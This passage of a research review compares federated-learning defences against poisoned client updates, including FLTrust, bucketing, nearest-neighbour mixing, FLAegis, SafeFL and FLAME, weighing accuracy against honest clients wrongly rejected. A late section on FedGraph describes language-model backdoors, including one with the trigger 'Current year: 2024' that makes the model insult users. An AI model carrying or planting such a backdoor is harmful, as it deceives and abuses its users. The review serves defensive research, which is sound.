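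Results also varied greatly between seeds. On very uneven data (α = 0.1), the attack succeeded 48% of the time against RepGuard and 86% against FLTrust, but the standard deviation for RepGuard was 31 points. In the first three seeds, the attack's success rate against RepGuard was 36%. Differences of a few points between defences tested once, or an unknown number of times, are therefore weak evidence that one combination of signals is better than another.

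Tusar and Sazid also rebuilt P4P, a defence that combines a probe of each model, a limit on the size of updates and a record of past suspicion. Its macro-F1 was 0.28, slightly below that of plain averaging. They suspect that it rejected honest clients with skewed data, which can easily happen when a rule acts on any one of several warnings. They worked from a description of P4P without its code, so the result may reflect their settings more than P4P itself.

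One ablation of RepGuard shows a possible trade-off between accuracy and protection. Without the server's own update mixed in, macro-F1 rose from 0.655 to 0.682, but the attack success rate also rose, from 49% to 71%. Mixing in that update seems to protect the model by pulling it towards the server's trusted data, while limiting what it learns from the clients.

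## The view that the server should discard less: weighting, mixing and conditional filtering

Hard filtering either keeps a client's update or discards it, however good the filter's signals are. A client just over the threshold loses all its influence, even though its score barely differs from that of a client just under it. Some researchers attribute much of the lost accuracy to this all-or-nothing rule. They propose that the server give doubtful updates less weight, blend updates before comparing them, or filter only in rounds that look suspicious.

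### What a tenth of the usual weight achieves

Suppose nine clients send 0 and a tenth client sends 10. The correct average is 1 if the tenth client is honest and 0 if it is malicious.

| Treatment of the tenth client | Result | Error if honest | Error if malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A tenth of the usual weight | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Rejection | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the server gives the update a tenth of the usual weight, the result is 0.1 × 10 / 9.1, or 0.11. The server therefore keeps 11% of what the client would have contributed at full weight, whether the client is honest or an attacker sending the same number.

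The lenient rule still compares well with rejection if large errors matter more than small ones. Its squared error is 0.21 lower than rejection's if the client is honest, and only 0.01 higher if the client is malicious. It gives the lowest expected squared error when the client has an 89% chance of being malicious. At a 50% chance, the best weight is slightly under half the usual one. Rejection is best only if the client is certain to be malicious.

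A small weight is little protection if attackers can send updates of any size. By sending 100 instead of 10, the attacker moves the average to 1.1 despite the reduced weight. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues recommend, prevents this by limiting how far each update can pull. The server starts from a guess v of the average and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖),

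where xᵢ is client i's update and τ is the limit. With v = 0 and τ = 5, the result is 0.5 whether the tenth client sends 10 or 1,000. In their test on uneven data without attackers, centred clipping was as accurate as plain averaging, unlike Krum and the two median rules. However, the server has to choose τ, and the right value depends on how much honest updates differ.

Over many rounds, giving a client a small weight can have a very different effect from rejecting it. If the clients' updates push the same part of the model towards different values, as in the example, the model settles at 0.11 however long training lasts. But an unusual client may hold a rare class that depends on parts of the model no other client's data affect, so no other update reverses its changes. If this client, at full weight, closes 1% of the remaining distance to its goal in each round, then after 500 rounds it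 has closed 99% of the distance at full weight, 42% at a tenth of the weight, and none if the server always rejects it. A small weight therefore delays learning the rare class but, unlike rejection, doesn't prevent it. The same arithmetic applies to a backdoor that no honest client's data contradict, so a small weight only delays that too.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, let the server judge updates by a reference of its own. The server collects a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would. If its update is g₀ and client i's update is gᵢ, the trust score and the combined update are

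TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

g = (1/Σ TSⱼ) · Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

A client whose cosine similarity to the server's update is 0.6 gets three times the weight of one at 0.2. Multiplying each client's update gᵢ by ‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the server's update g₀, so attackers gain nothing by scaling theirs up. This also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues consider more likely to come from honest clients.

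Across six datasets, FLTrust's accuracy under untargeted attacks was at most four points below that of plain averaging with no attack. FLTrust also lost little accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10 it reached 82%, compared with 84% for plain averaging, 76% for the trimmed mean and 46% for Krum. Cao and colleagues say FLTrust outperformed the other robust rules because it considers every update, whereas those rules exclude some.

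But FLTrust does exclude some clients, because it clips negative cosine similarities to a weight of zero. When Cao and colleagues removed this clipping in a test with no attackers, accuracy on uneven digit data fell from 95% to 72%. The clipping affects only negative scores, so some of the 100 honest clients must have had them, and the full version of FLTrust would have ignored those clients. Its accuracy was still within a percentage point of plain averaging. FLTrust is therefore partly a hard filter, and its good results don't show that rejection itself is harmful.

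Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust works well if the server's data do not differ too much from the clients' data overall. They also found that adding the server's own update to the average with full trust reduced accuracy from 95% to 93% without an attack, and from 94% to 6% under an attack designed to defeat FLTrust.

### Reduced weights for borderline clients

Two designs from 2026 need no trusted data. In January, Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, proposed watching each client's training loss. Each client reports its loss ℓ, and the server computes the relative change since the previous round:

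Δ = |ℓ_now − ℓ_before| / ℓ_before.

The server flags a client if its loss jumps, or if its loss barely moves while still high. A flagged client stays in the average with a smaller weight for a set number of rounds, and regains full weight if it behaves normally during that time. An honest client flagged by mistake therefore loses some influence temporarily instead of being excluded.

With five clients, one of them malicious, the method reached 84% accuracy on uneven digit data, compared with 41% for plain averaging. This is weak evidence for soft weighting, because Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the same detector with outright rejection. They also do not fully describe the attack. Their malicious client misreports its loss, but plain averaging ignores reported losses, so the client must also have sent harmful updates to reduce accuracy to 41%. An attacker who sent harmful updates and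 reported a smoothly falling loss would avoid detection.

In September, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, combined a filter with soft weights. The server compares each client with the sum of all clients' contributions and rejects those whose cosine similarity c is below a threshold. The others get a weight proportional to

bᵢ = 1/(1 − cᵢ).

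As with GeminiGuard's trust scores, this weighting cannot restore a client that the filter has rejected. FedCC discards less, since it excludes rejected clients from only one layer. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that their automatic split into two groups could exclude up to half of the honest clients when there is no attack, so they add an optional check for whether a split is needed.

The formula can also give little weight to honest clients who pass. An update with a similarity of 0.99 gets ten times the weight of one with 0.9. This would favour attackers who stay closer to the average than honest clients do, and some attacks are designed to do that. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) measured one such attack, which adds a small, carefully chosen deviation to the average honest update. The malicious updates had an average similarity of 0.69 to the typical direction, compared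 with 0.23 for honest ones. At those values, the formula would give each attacker about 2.5 times the weight of an honest client.

### Mixing updates before combining them

Rules based on finding a typical update can fail when no client is typical. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a large group in which about half the clients send 1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return 1 or −1.

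Their remedy, called bucketing, has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the clients and divides them into small groups of size s.
2. It averages the updates within each group.
3. It applies the robust rule to the group averages.

With groups of two, about half the pairs contain one client of each kind and average to 0, so the median of the pair averages is almost certain to be 0. In general, differences between honest clients partly cancel within each group, so averaging in groups of s reduces the variance between honest groups by a factor of s.

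Malicious updates get mixed in too, and a single one contaminates its whole group. The table shows this for 20 clients, four of them malicious.

| Group size | Variance between honest groups | Expected share of groups with an attacker | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 37% | 40% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 62% | 80% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 72% | 100% |

The honest members of a group dilute the malicious update, but the attacker can compensate by sending a larger one. A median does not protect reliably once most groups contain an attacker, so groups of four would be too large here. Karimireddy and colleagues found that groups of two were usually enough.

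They repeated their tests on uneven digit data, including the "mimic" attack that copies an honest client, with groups of two.

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with pairs | Copying attack | Copying attack, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median of each weight | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
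| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Without attackers, pairing recovered most of the accuracy that the two median rules had lost. This is good evidence that discarding less can help, because the rules and data stayed the same and only the mixing changed. But pairing cannot remove the minimum error that the same paper proves every algorithm must have.

Mixing also does little for a client that is the only unusual one. If the server pairs the ten clients in the earlier example, one pair averages 5 and the other four average 0, so the median is still 0. Mixing helps most when clients differ from one another in many ways, as they do when each holds data for only a few digits.

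Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, criticise bucketing for relying on random groups, which reduces the typical variance but weakens protection in the worst case. In their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of attackers to guard against.

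With f = 2, the nine clients that sent 0 in the example still have a value of 0 after mixing. The tenth client's value falls from 10 to 1.25, because the server averages it with seven zeros. No other client's average includes the 10, so the outlier has little influence whether it is honest or malicious. But malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones can end up in many clients' averages.

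The method comes with a guarantee. If a rule's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, adding nearest-neighbour mixing gives a new factor of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

This is a large improvement when attackers are rare. With four attackers among 17 clients, as in the paper's main test, 8f/(n − f) is about 2.5, so the upper bound for κ′ is larger than κ. At that proportion of attackers, the evidence for mixing has to come from experiments.

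Allouah and colleagues tested five attacks on very uneven digit data (α = 0.1). The table gives each method's accuracy under the attack that harmed it most. Plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy when there were no attackers.

| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median of each weight | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
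| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Nearest-neighbour mixing gave every aggregation rule by far its best worst-case accuracy, while bucketing lowered the geometric median's worst-case accuracy below its level without mixing. Against one attack, however, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and only 81.3% with nearest-neighbour mixing. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which probably overstates how well every method performs. Even so, the best worst-case result was 19 points below plain averaging without an attack, so mixing still leaves much of the damage when a quarter of clients are malicious and data are very uneven.

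### Filtering only when a round looks suspicious

A filter that runs in every round rejects honest clients even when nobody is attacking. Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, argue that attacks are rare in practice, so most of these rejections are unnecessary. Their server first checks whether an attack seems likely and rejects clients only if it does.

The check compares each client's model with the previous shared model and with the last model that the server accepted from the same client. If any cosine similarity is below 0.5, the server measures how far every client's model is from the previous shared model. It then rejects clients whose distance exceeds

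μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in that round. The default value of λ is 0.5.

That default would reject about 31% of clients in every round if all of them were honest and their distances followed a normal curve. With a threshold of 0.5, the check correctly judged whether an attack was under way in at least 93% of rounds. If it raised a false alarm in 7% of attack-free rounds, the average loss would fall from 31% of honest updates to about 2%. The benefit disappears if attacks are frequent, because the filter then runs most of the time.

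A larger λ could protect honest clients when the filter runs, but it could also protect attackers. Suppose there are ten clients, with every attacker at distance 1 and every honest client at distance 0. With λ = 0.5, the filter would catch all the attackers if there were four. With λ = 2, it would catch a lone attacker, but two attackers would raise the cut-off to 1.04 and both escape. Han and colleagues used λ = 2 in their backdoor tests, which had one attacker among ten clients. They report that accuracy stayed close to the level without an attack, but not how often the backdoor worked, so these tests do not show that the filter stopped it.

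The check can miss attacks that use small updates. Clients start from the shared model, so an update must be at least 87% as long as the weight vector it changes before the cosine similarity can fall to 0.5. Updates that large are more plausible early in training than later, and Han and colleagues began their attacks early. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the defence, though they suggest changes to handle attackers who do.

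### Attacks too weak to detect

Abed and colleagues argue that an attack too weak to trigger a filter may also be too weak to do much harm. They make this argument for PoCQ, a defence for networks without a central server. Small committees of clients check each update against the other updates they hold. A committee member votes to reject an update if its size is abnormal in at least two of the model's four layers, or if it points clearly against the typical direction. Repeated rejections suspend a client only temporarily, because honest clients with unusual data can also fail these tests.

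Abed and colleagues trained a classifier of colon tissue images with 20 clients, four of which added random noise to their updates. With the weakest noise, PoCQ rejected 2% of malicious updates, and accuracy was 74.65%. With the strongest, it rejected all of them, and accuracy was 77.15%. It rejected at most 0.4% of honest updates at every noise level. They conclude that undetected noise is harmless because averaging absorbs it, leaving "little to defend against".

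The results do not establish this. Without an attack, PoCQ reached 77.59% accuracy, about three points more than with the weakest noise. Plain averaging also fell by about three points, from 77.57% to between 74.3% and 74.7%, at the two noise levels where the researchers tested it. Undetected noise may therefore have reduced accuracy. But stronger undetected noise should then have reduced it more, and at four times the weakest noise level, where PoCQ still missed 87% of malicious updates, its accuracy was higher, at 76.26%. Chance variation between runs may explain part of the differences.

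Other results in the paper support leniency more strongly. PoCQ detected none of the malicious updates in the attack that stays close to the honest average, yet the model's accuracy was 76.74%. Plain averaging did slightly better, at 77.02%. A rival defence that rejected an average of 77% of honest updates reached only 71.0% accuracy across the five attacks, compared with 76.7% for PoCQ.

This tolerance depends on attackers remaining a small minority, so an attack that does little harm at first can do much more after the defence excludes other clients. In another test, PoCQ removed six clients for dishonest voting and suspended four honest ones. Of the original 20 clients, ten remained active, including four attackers that PoCQ could not reliably detect, and accuracy fell to 67.72%.

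Random noise is also an unusually mild attack because it has no consistent direction. Suppose four of 20 clients each add independent noise of size σ to a weight. The average changes by about 0.1σ per round, but only by about 0.7σ over 50 rounds, because many of the changes cancel. If all four instead push the weight by σ in the same direction every round, the average moves by 10σ, about 14 times as much. Both figures ignore any correction by honest training. Karimireddy and colleagues note that small, consistent biases can accumulate until training fails, even though each one is hard to detect.

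### Small weights and backdoors

The argument that undetected attacks are harmless is weakest for backdoors, which can succeed without lowering accuracy. PoCQ's tests did not include them. In FLTrust's tests on uneven digit data under plain averaging, a backdoor worked on 100% of triggered images, while main-task accuracy rose to 98%, from 96% without the attack. Cao and colleagues suspect that the attackers' extra training examples helped the model generalise.

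Defenders of soft weighting reply that averaging dilutes a backdoor in every round. Cao and colleagues note that attackers multiply their updates to counter this, and FLTrust removes that advantage by rescaling all updates to the same length. With rescaling, the backdoor succeeded at most 3% of the time across six datasets. Without it, the same attack reduced accuracy on the digit data from 95% to 6%, even with the trust scores still in place. Rescaling was therefore essential, but the test does not show whether it would be enough without the trust scores.

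How well dilution works depends on whether honest training erodes the backdoor. Suppose that in each round the attackers, at full weight, move the model 1% of the remaining distance towards a working backdoor, and honest training undoes 1% of their progress. The model settles halfway to the backdoor, but if the server cuts the attackers' influence to about a tenth, it settles at about 10% of the distance, which may be too little for the backdoor to work. If honest training undoes nothing, the attackers eventually succeed at any weight above zero, and a cap on the length of each update only delays them.

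Experiments give mixed evidence on whether a server can safely keep a small part of the malicious updates. FeRA suppressed one backdoor almost completely while keeping a tenth of each flagged update. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the filter that caught 84% of malicious updates reduced the attackers' share of the average to about 4%, but the backdoors still worked on more than a quarter of triggered images. That success rate is averaged over several attacks, so the filter may have stopped some of them almost completely and missed others.

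## What strict filtering costs in practice: how many honest updates are lost, and whose

The harm a filter does is easiest to measure when nobody is attacking, because every update it rejects is honest and any drop in accuracy cannot be due to missed attackers.

### Runs without attackers

Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) tested their defence, *FLAegis*, on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset with one client per writer. All 50 clients took part in each of 50 rounds. FLAegis replaces each weight in a client's model with one of 45 symbols, based on the range it falls in, and compares clients by the cosine similarity of the resulting sequences. If a clustering method finds more than one group, the server splits the clients into two groups and drops the smaller one.

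In six runs without attackers, FLAegis wrongly rejected 18–24% of the honest clients, or about ten in an average round. The global model's accuracy still averaged 83.4%, about a point below the 84.5% that plain averaging reached with all 50 clients.

The rejections explain only part of that one-point drop in accuracy. For each weight, FLAegis estimates how the accepted clients' values are distributed and uses the most common value instead of the average. With the same filter but plain averaging, accuracy was 84.0%. Losing a fifth of the honest clients therefore lowered accuracy by about half a point, and the method of combining the remaining updates lowered it by another half.

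The loss was probably small because the clients' data overlapped heavily. The average client had examples of 47 of the 62 characters, so a typical character appeared in the data of about 38 clients. Rejecting ten clients could not remove such a character from training.

Dou, Wang and colleagues (*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, 2025) found much larger losses on CIFAR-10. They used 100 clients, all active in every round, and divided the images so that about half of each class went to a tenth of the clients. They compared seven existing filters with two versions of their own filter, SafeFL.

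SafeFL's server keeps the first 25 shared models and creates 100 artificial images from them. It adjusts these images until training on them changes the model much as the clients' data did, then measures each client's loss on them. One version clusters the losses and accepts the clients in the largest cluster, while the other accepts clients whose loss is at or below the median. The table gives the results without attackers.

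| Defence | Honest clients rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0% | 85% |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 0% | 84% |
| SafeFL, median version | 6% | 82% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 81% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 81% |
| FedREDefense | 22% | 81% |
| FreqFed | 19% | 79% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 75% |
| FLAME | 43% | 72% |

The 6% false positive rate for SafeFL's median version conflicts with its rule, which rejects about half the clients in every round. The other rows mostly fit the idea that false positives reduce accuracy. The correlation between the share of honest clients rejected and accuracy is −0.92 without DeepSight and −0.60 with it.

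DeepSight lost ten points of accuracy without rejecting any client's update, so false positives can't explain the loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, FLAME clips the updates it accepts, shortening any that are longer than the median, and then adds random noise in proportion to that median. Both steps can lower accuracy even if the filter makes no mistakes. DeepSight may also lose accuracy through clipping.

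DeepSight's 75% accuracy without an attack may partly reflect an unlucky run, since Dou and colleagues give only one figure for each setting. Clipping should lower accuracy under attack too, yet DeepSight reached 80% on the same task in two of the backdoor tests, while rejecting 17% of honest clients. On the other four datasets, its accuracy without an attack was within four points of that of the clustering version of SafeFL.

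Two filters can reject similar numbers of honest clients and lose different amounts of accuracy. On handwritten digits without an attack, FLDetector rejected 48% of clients and reached 96% accuracy, while FLAME rejected 43% and reached 91%. The best defences reached 98%. FLDetector predicts each client's update from past rounds and rejects clients whose updates deviate from the prediction. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, which FLDetector does not, so its extra loss could come from those two steps or from rejecting clients whose data mattered more.

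Privacy protection can also increase false positives. Dou and colleagues had clients add random noise to their models before sending them, which makes it harder to infer anything about their data. At the highest noise level, with no attackers, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 19% for DeepSight, from 5% to 27% for BackdoorIndicator, and from 0% to 11% for SafeFL's clustering version. Plain averaging, which rejects no updates, fell to 70% accuracy, and SafeFL's clustering version was only a point lower, so the noise reduced its accuracy far more than the rejections did.

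### Rejections under attack

FLAegis made fewer mistakes when there were obvious attackers. Against three attacks, including one that falsified labels, it classified every client correctly once at least 10% were malicious. This is probably because obvious attackers form the smaller group by themselves, whereas without attackers any split must exclude honest clients. Testing a filter only against crude attacks may therefore greatly understate how many honest clients it would exclude in ordinary use.

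Two other attacks, min-max and min-sum, keep malicious updates within the normal spread of the other updates. With five attackers among the 50 clients, FLAegis misclassified 27% of clients, or nearly 14, against each attack. Even if it missed all five attackers, it must have rejected about nine honest clients. With ten or more attackers, it classified at least 95% of clients correctly, probably because a larger group is easier to identify as a cluster.

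In the tests with five attackers, those the filter missed probably caused most of the loss in accuracy. With plain averaging after the filter, accuracy was about 80.7%, three points lower than in the attack-free runs, where the filter had also rejected about a fifth of honest clients. Accuracy recovered to 83.3% under the full version of FLAegis, which combines updates in a way that can limit the influence of missed attackers.

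Mármol Campos and colleagues also tested attackers who all copy one update. With 40% of clients malicious, FLAegis misclassified 18% of clients. Accuracy was 82% with the full defence and 59% when plain averaging followed the filter. When the researchers compared the original weights instead of the symbols, the filter classified every client correctly.

This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for perfect imitation, because the attackers had no access to honest clients' updates and probably copied an update from their own group.

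Dou and colleagues reported how often defences rejected honest clients and accepted attackers when under attack, but the two columns of error rates appear to be swapped. In one test, for example, FLAME classified 78% of clients correctly. This matches the reported error rates only if it rejected 28% of the 70 honest clients and accepted 9% of the 30 attackers. The table swaps the columns back and shows results for an untargeted attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean, again on CIFAR-10.

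| Defence | Honest clients rejected | Attackers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFL, clustering version | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| SafeFL, median version | 13% | 3% | 80% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 2% | 79% |
| FLAME | 28% | 9% | 77% |
| FreqFed | 14% | 4% | 75% |
| FLTrust | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| DeepSight | 12% | 12% | 74% |
| FedREDefense | 10% | 27% | 69% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 24% | 34% | 62% |

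In this test, being too lenient reduced accuracy more than being too strict. Accuracy correlated much more strongly with the share of attackers accepted (−0.96) than with the share of honest clients rejected (−0.50). FLAME rejected almost three times as many honest clients as FedREDefense, but it accepted far fewer attackers and its model was eight points more accurate.

### What evaluations tend to miss

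Many defences were designed for clients with similar data. Of the 17 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, ten assume that clients have the same mix of labels, six allow for similar or different mixes, and one, FoolsGold, assumes that the mixes differ. FoolsGold treats clients as suspect when their updates are too similar, so the honest clients at risk are those with ordinary, similar data.

Dou and colleagues also tested a much more uneven split, in which each client held only three of the ten classes. Across six attacks, the seven existing filters correctly classified an average of 79% of clients, down from 83%. SafeFL's clustering version correctly classified 96.5%, down from 98%. These figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how much of the decline came from misclassifying honest clients.

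Another of their tests varied the unevenness of the data in steps from 0.1 to 0.9, but it is unclear which end is more uneven. Their formula divides ten classes evenly among the clients at 0.1, yet they describe 0.1 as extreme heterogeneity. Most filters did better at 0.9 than at 0.1, so uneven data helped them if the formula is right and harmed them if the description is right.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the evaluations in 50 papers on defences. About half used evenly distributed data, which are easier to defend. Around 30% relied solely on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so simple that a model may stay accurate even if the defence does little. About 40% used only simple attacks, which the FLAegis results suggest can also make a filter's false-positive rate look low. Only two of the 50 papers reported results for individual clients.

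Large benchmarks can have some of the same gaps. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 attacks and 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings, including uneven data. But they used two image datasets in which every class is about equally common, and measured only overall accuracy and attack success. Neither measure shows which honest clients a defence rejected.

### Clients with rare data

In 2020, researchers introduced a backdoor attack that makes honest clients with rare data harder to protect. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attackers train on inputs that seldom appear in ordinary data, such as digits from historical documents added to a set of modern handwriting. An honest archive that trained on correctly labelled historical digits would also send an unusual update, so a filter strict enough to stop the attackers might reject the archive's update too.

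How long a rejection lasts strongly affects how many honest updates are lost. Dou and colleagues ignored a suspect's update only for the current round, because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. In FLDetector's original design, Khan and colleagues explain, the server stops training when it detects a suspect, removes that client and starts again. If an honest client had a 5% chance of a false alarm in each round, independently of other rounds, permanent removal would have a 92% chance of excluding it within 50 rounds. A client with rare data could be excluded much sooner.

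Some methods give such clients models of their own. Ditto, from 2021, lets each client train a personal model, with a penalty that controls how far it moves from the shared one. A client whose update the server rejects can then still have a model that suits its data. But other clients learn nothing from the rejected update, so a hospital with the only examples of a rare disease could not help the other hospitals recognise it.

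An honest client with a broken camera or careless labelling may send harmful updates, and rejecting them could improve the shared model. Such a rejection still counts as a false positive, just as rejecting the archive does. The corrupted client that Pérez-Corral and colleagues detected is an example of an unreliable client, with bad data but no harmful aim. A server that could tell unreliable clients from malicious ones might keep asking the unreliable ones for updates in case the fault is temporary, while excluding the malicious ones permanently.

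### How average accuracy hides the loss

Losing a rare class barely lowers overall accuracy, so the FLAegis results could hide such a loss. Each of the 62 characters makes up only 1.6% of the test images on average. The half-point loss after filtering could therefore mean that the model became slightly worse at everything, or that it failed completely on one rare letter.

An average across clients can also hide large differences between them. If a model is 90% accurate for 95 clients and 30% accurate for the other five, its average accuracy is 87%, the same as if it were 87% accurate for every client. Khan and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between clients under the trimmed mean and under FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack. They recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class, especially when some classes are rare.

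The fairness test used by Dou and colleagues could not have found this kind of harm. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into odd-numbered and even-numbered labels and compared the model's results for the two groups. Each group contained five classes, so averaging could easily hide the loss of one. One of their two measures, equalised odds, makes little sense here because it compares groups among examples with the same true label, and all such examples belong to the same group.

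A more useful test would record how often the filter rejected each honest client's updates and compare that with the model's accuracy on the client's own data. If accuracy was lowest for the clients rejected most often, this would suggest that filtering harms them in a way that overall accuracy doesn't show. It would not prove that the rejections were the cause, since unusual data may be harder to learn even when the server accepts every update.

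### Removing honest clients at random

Comparing defences can't isolate the effect of false positives, because the defences may differ in other ways. FedCC and its rivals, for example, differ in how they combine updates as well as in which ones they reject. Abed and colleagues' comparison of PoCQ with a stricter defence has the same problem. Changing the threshold of a single filter can't isolate the effect either, because it changes both how many clients the filter rejects and which ones.

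A better experiment would start with a run without attackers and record which clients the filter rejects in each round. Three further runs would then use plain averaging:

- one with all the clients
- one without the clients the filter rejected
- one without the same number of clients, chosen at random

Comparing a run that keeps every update with one that drops some at random would show how much accuracy is lost by having fewer updates. Comparing the random run with one that drops the same number of updates, chosen by the filter, would show how much more is lost by rejecting those particular clients. If the complete defence did worse still, the rest of the loss would come from clipping, noise or other changes to the accepted updates.

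The researchers would need to repeat each run several times. They should also try removing the same randomly chosen clients in every round, since a filter may keep rejecting the same clients. To extend the test to attacks, they could remove the known attackers by hand in all three comparison runs.

Mármol Campos and colleagues unintentionally came close to running this experiment. In every round, they chose the attackers at random from the same 50 clients. Against three attacks, FLAegis rejected every attacker and no honest clients, so the server in effect removed clients at random. The table compares these runs, at 20% attackers, with the attack-free runs in which the filter rejected a similar number of clients. All figures are for plain averaging of the accepted updates.

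| Clients in the average | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50 | 84.5% |
| 40 chosen at random | 84.0% |
| About 39 chosen by the filter | 84.0% |

The filter did no more harm to accuracy than removing 20 clients at random, which gave 84.7%, so even the half-point loss may be due to chance. On these data, false positives had no clear effect on overall accuracy, although accuracy may still have fallen for individual writers or characters.

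Dou and colleagues' results for FLAME suggest the opposite. The next table shows how many clients FLAME accepted in an average round, both without an attack and under the five CIFAR-10 attacks in which it accepted fewer than 10% of attackers. One of the backdoor attacks splits its trigger among the attackers, and another amplifies their updates.

| Attack | Honest clients accepted | Attackers accepted | Accuracy |
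|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 of 100 | none present | 72% |
| Trimmed-mean attack | 50 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 77% |
| Trimmed-mean attack and split trigger | 53 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 79% |
| Split trigger | 54 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 78% |
| Amplified updates | 56 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 79% |
| Split trigger and amplified updates | 59 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 80% |

FLAME accepted more honest clients without an attack than under four of the five attacks, yet its accuracy was five to eight points lower. The number of honest updates cannot explain this difference, but the choice of clients might. If FLAME had rejected every client in four of the ten groups, each of which held half the images of one class, training would have lost two-thirds of the images of those four classes. Rejecting 40% of clients at random would have removed only about 40% of each class's images.

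FLAME's clipping and noise could also have contributed to the loss. Both depend on the median length of the updates, which an attack can change, so they may have done more damage in the attack-free run. An attack-free run of FLAME on 57 randomly chosen clients, with the same clipping and noise, would show how much of the loss came from FLAME's choice of clients.

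## Whether a stricter threshold must discard more honest updates

If each client's score stays fixed, a stricter threshold can never reject fewer honest clients. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears to break this rule, because raising a threshold caught more attackers while rejecting fewer honest clients. The clients fine-tune, or adapt, a language model already trained on general text. Each client trains only a low-rank adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged.

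### A threshold that decides which clients are linked

FedGraph's server takes these steps in each round:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of updates, and links two clients if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
2. It describes each client by three numbers: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, and how close it is to all the others.
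3. It groups these descriptions with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense clusters and marks stray points as outliers. A cluster must contain more than half of the clients.
4. It rejects the outliers and averages the remaining updates.

In the threshold test, four of ten clients planted a backdoor that made the model insult the user. The table shows the averages over five attacks and the results for one of them, Sleeper, whose trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024".

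| Link threshold | Attackers rejected | Honest rejected | Attackers rejected, Sleeper | Honest rejected, Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85.0% | 8.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 4.5% | 80.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.80 | 95.5% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.85 | 94.5% | 2.7% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.90 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |

The size of the steps between the reported rates suggests that each attack's figures are based on about 40 malicious and 60 honest updates. If so, moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 caught about 22 more of 200 malicious updates and discarded 19 fewer of 300 honest ones. The differences above 0.80 are three updates or fewer, so they mean little.

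Between 0.70 and 0.90, the detection rate rose and the share of honest updates discarded fell for four of the five attacks. The reverse happened for Sleeper. Neither result could occur in a single round with a threshold on a fixed score, because a stricter threshold would reject every client that a looser one rejects.

The sets of clients that FedGraph rejects at different thresholds are not nested, because the threshold changes the descriptions that the server clusters. Suppose four attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to one another, four of the six honest clients have a similarity of 0.75 to one another, and no other pair is above 0.60. At a threshold of 0.70, the attackers and the four similar honest clients each have three links. If distance is counted in links, these eight clients have the same description and form the majority, so the server rejects only the other two honest clients.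 At 0.90, only the attackers still have links. The six honest clients now share a description and form the majority, so the server rejects all four attackers and neither of the clients it rejected at 0.70.

So a higher link threshold sets a stricter standard for which clients count as similar, but not for which clients the server accepts. Some of the differences in the table may also be due to chance, since each setting needs its own training run and the updates differ from run to run.

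The test provides little evidence about accuracy. Chen, Xu and colleagues report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It was 353 with FedGraph and over 250,000 with plain averaging, while a working model of this size usually scores below about 20. All the models therefore seem to have been badly damaged, so the comparison cannot show how much the honest updates that were kept contributed to accuracy.

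### When attackers do not resemble one another

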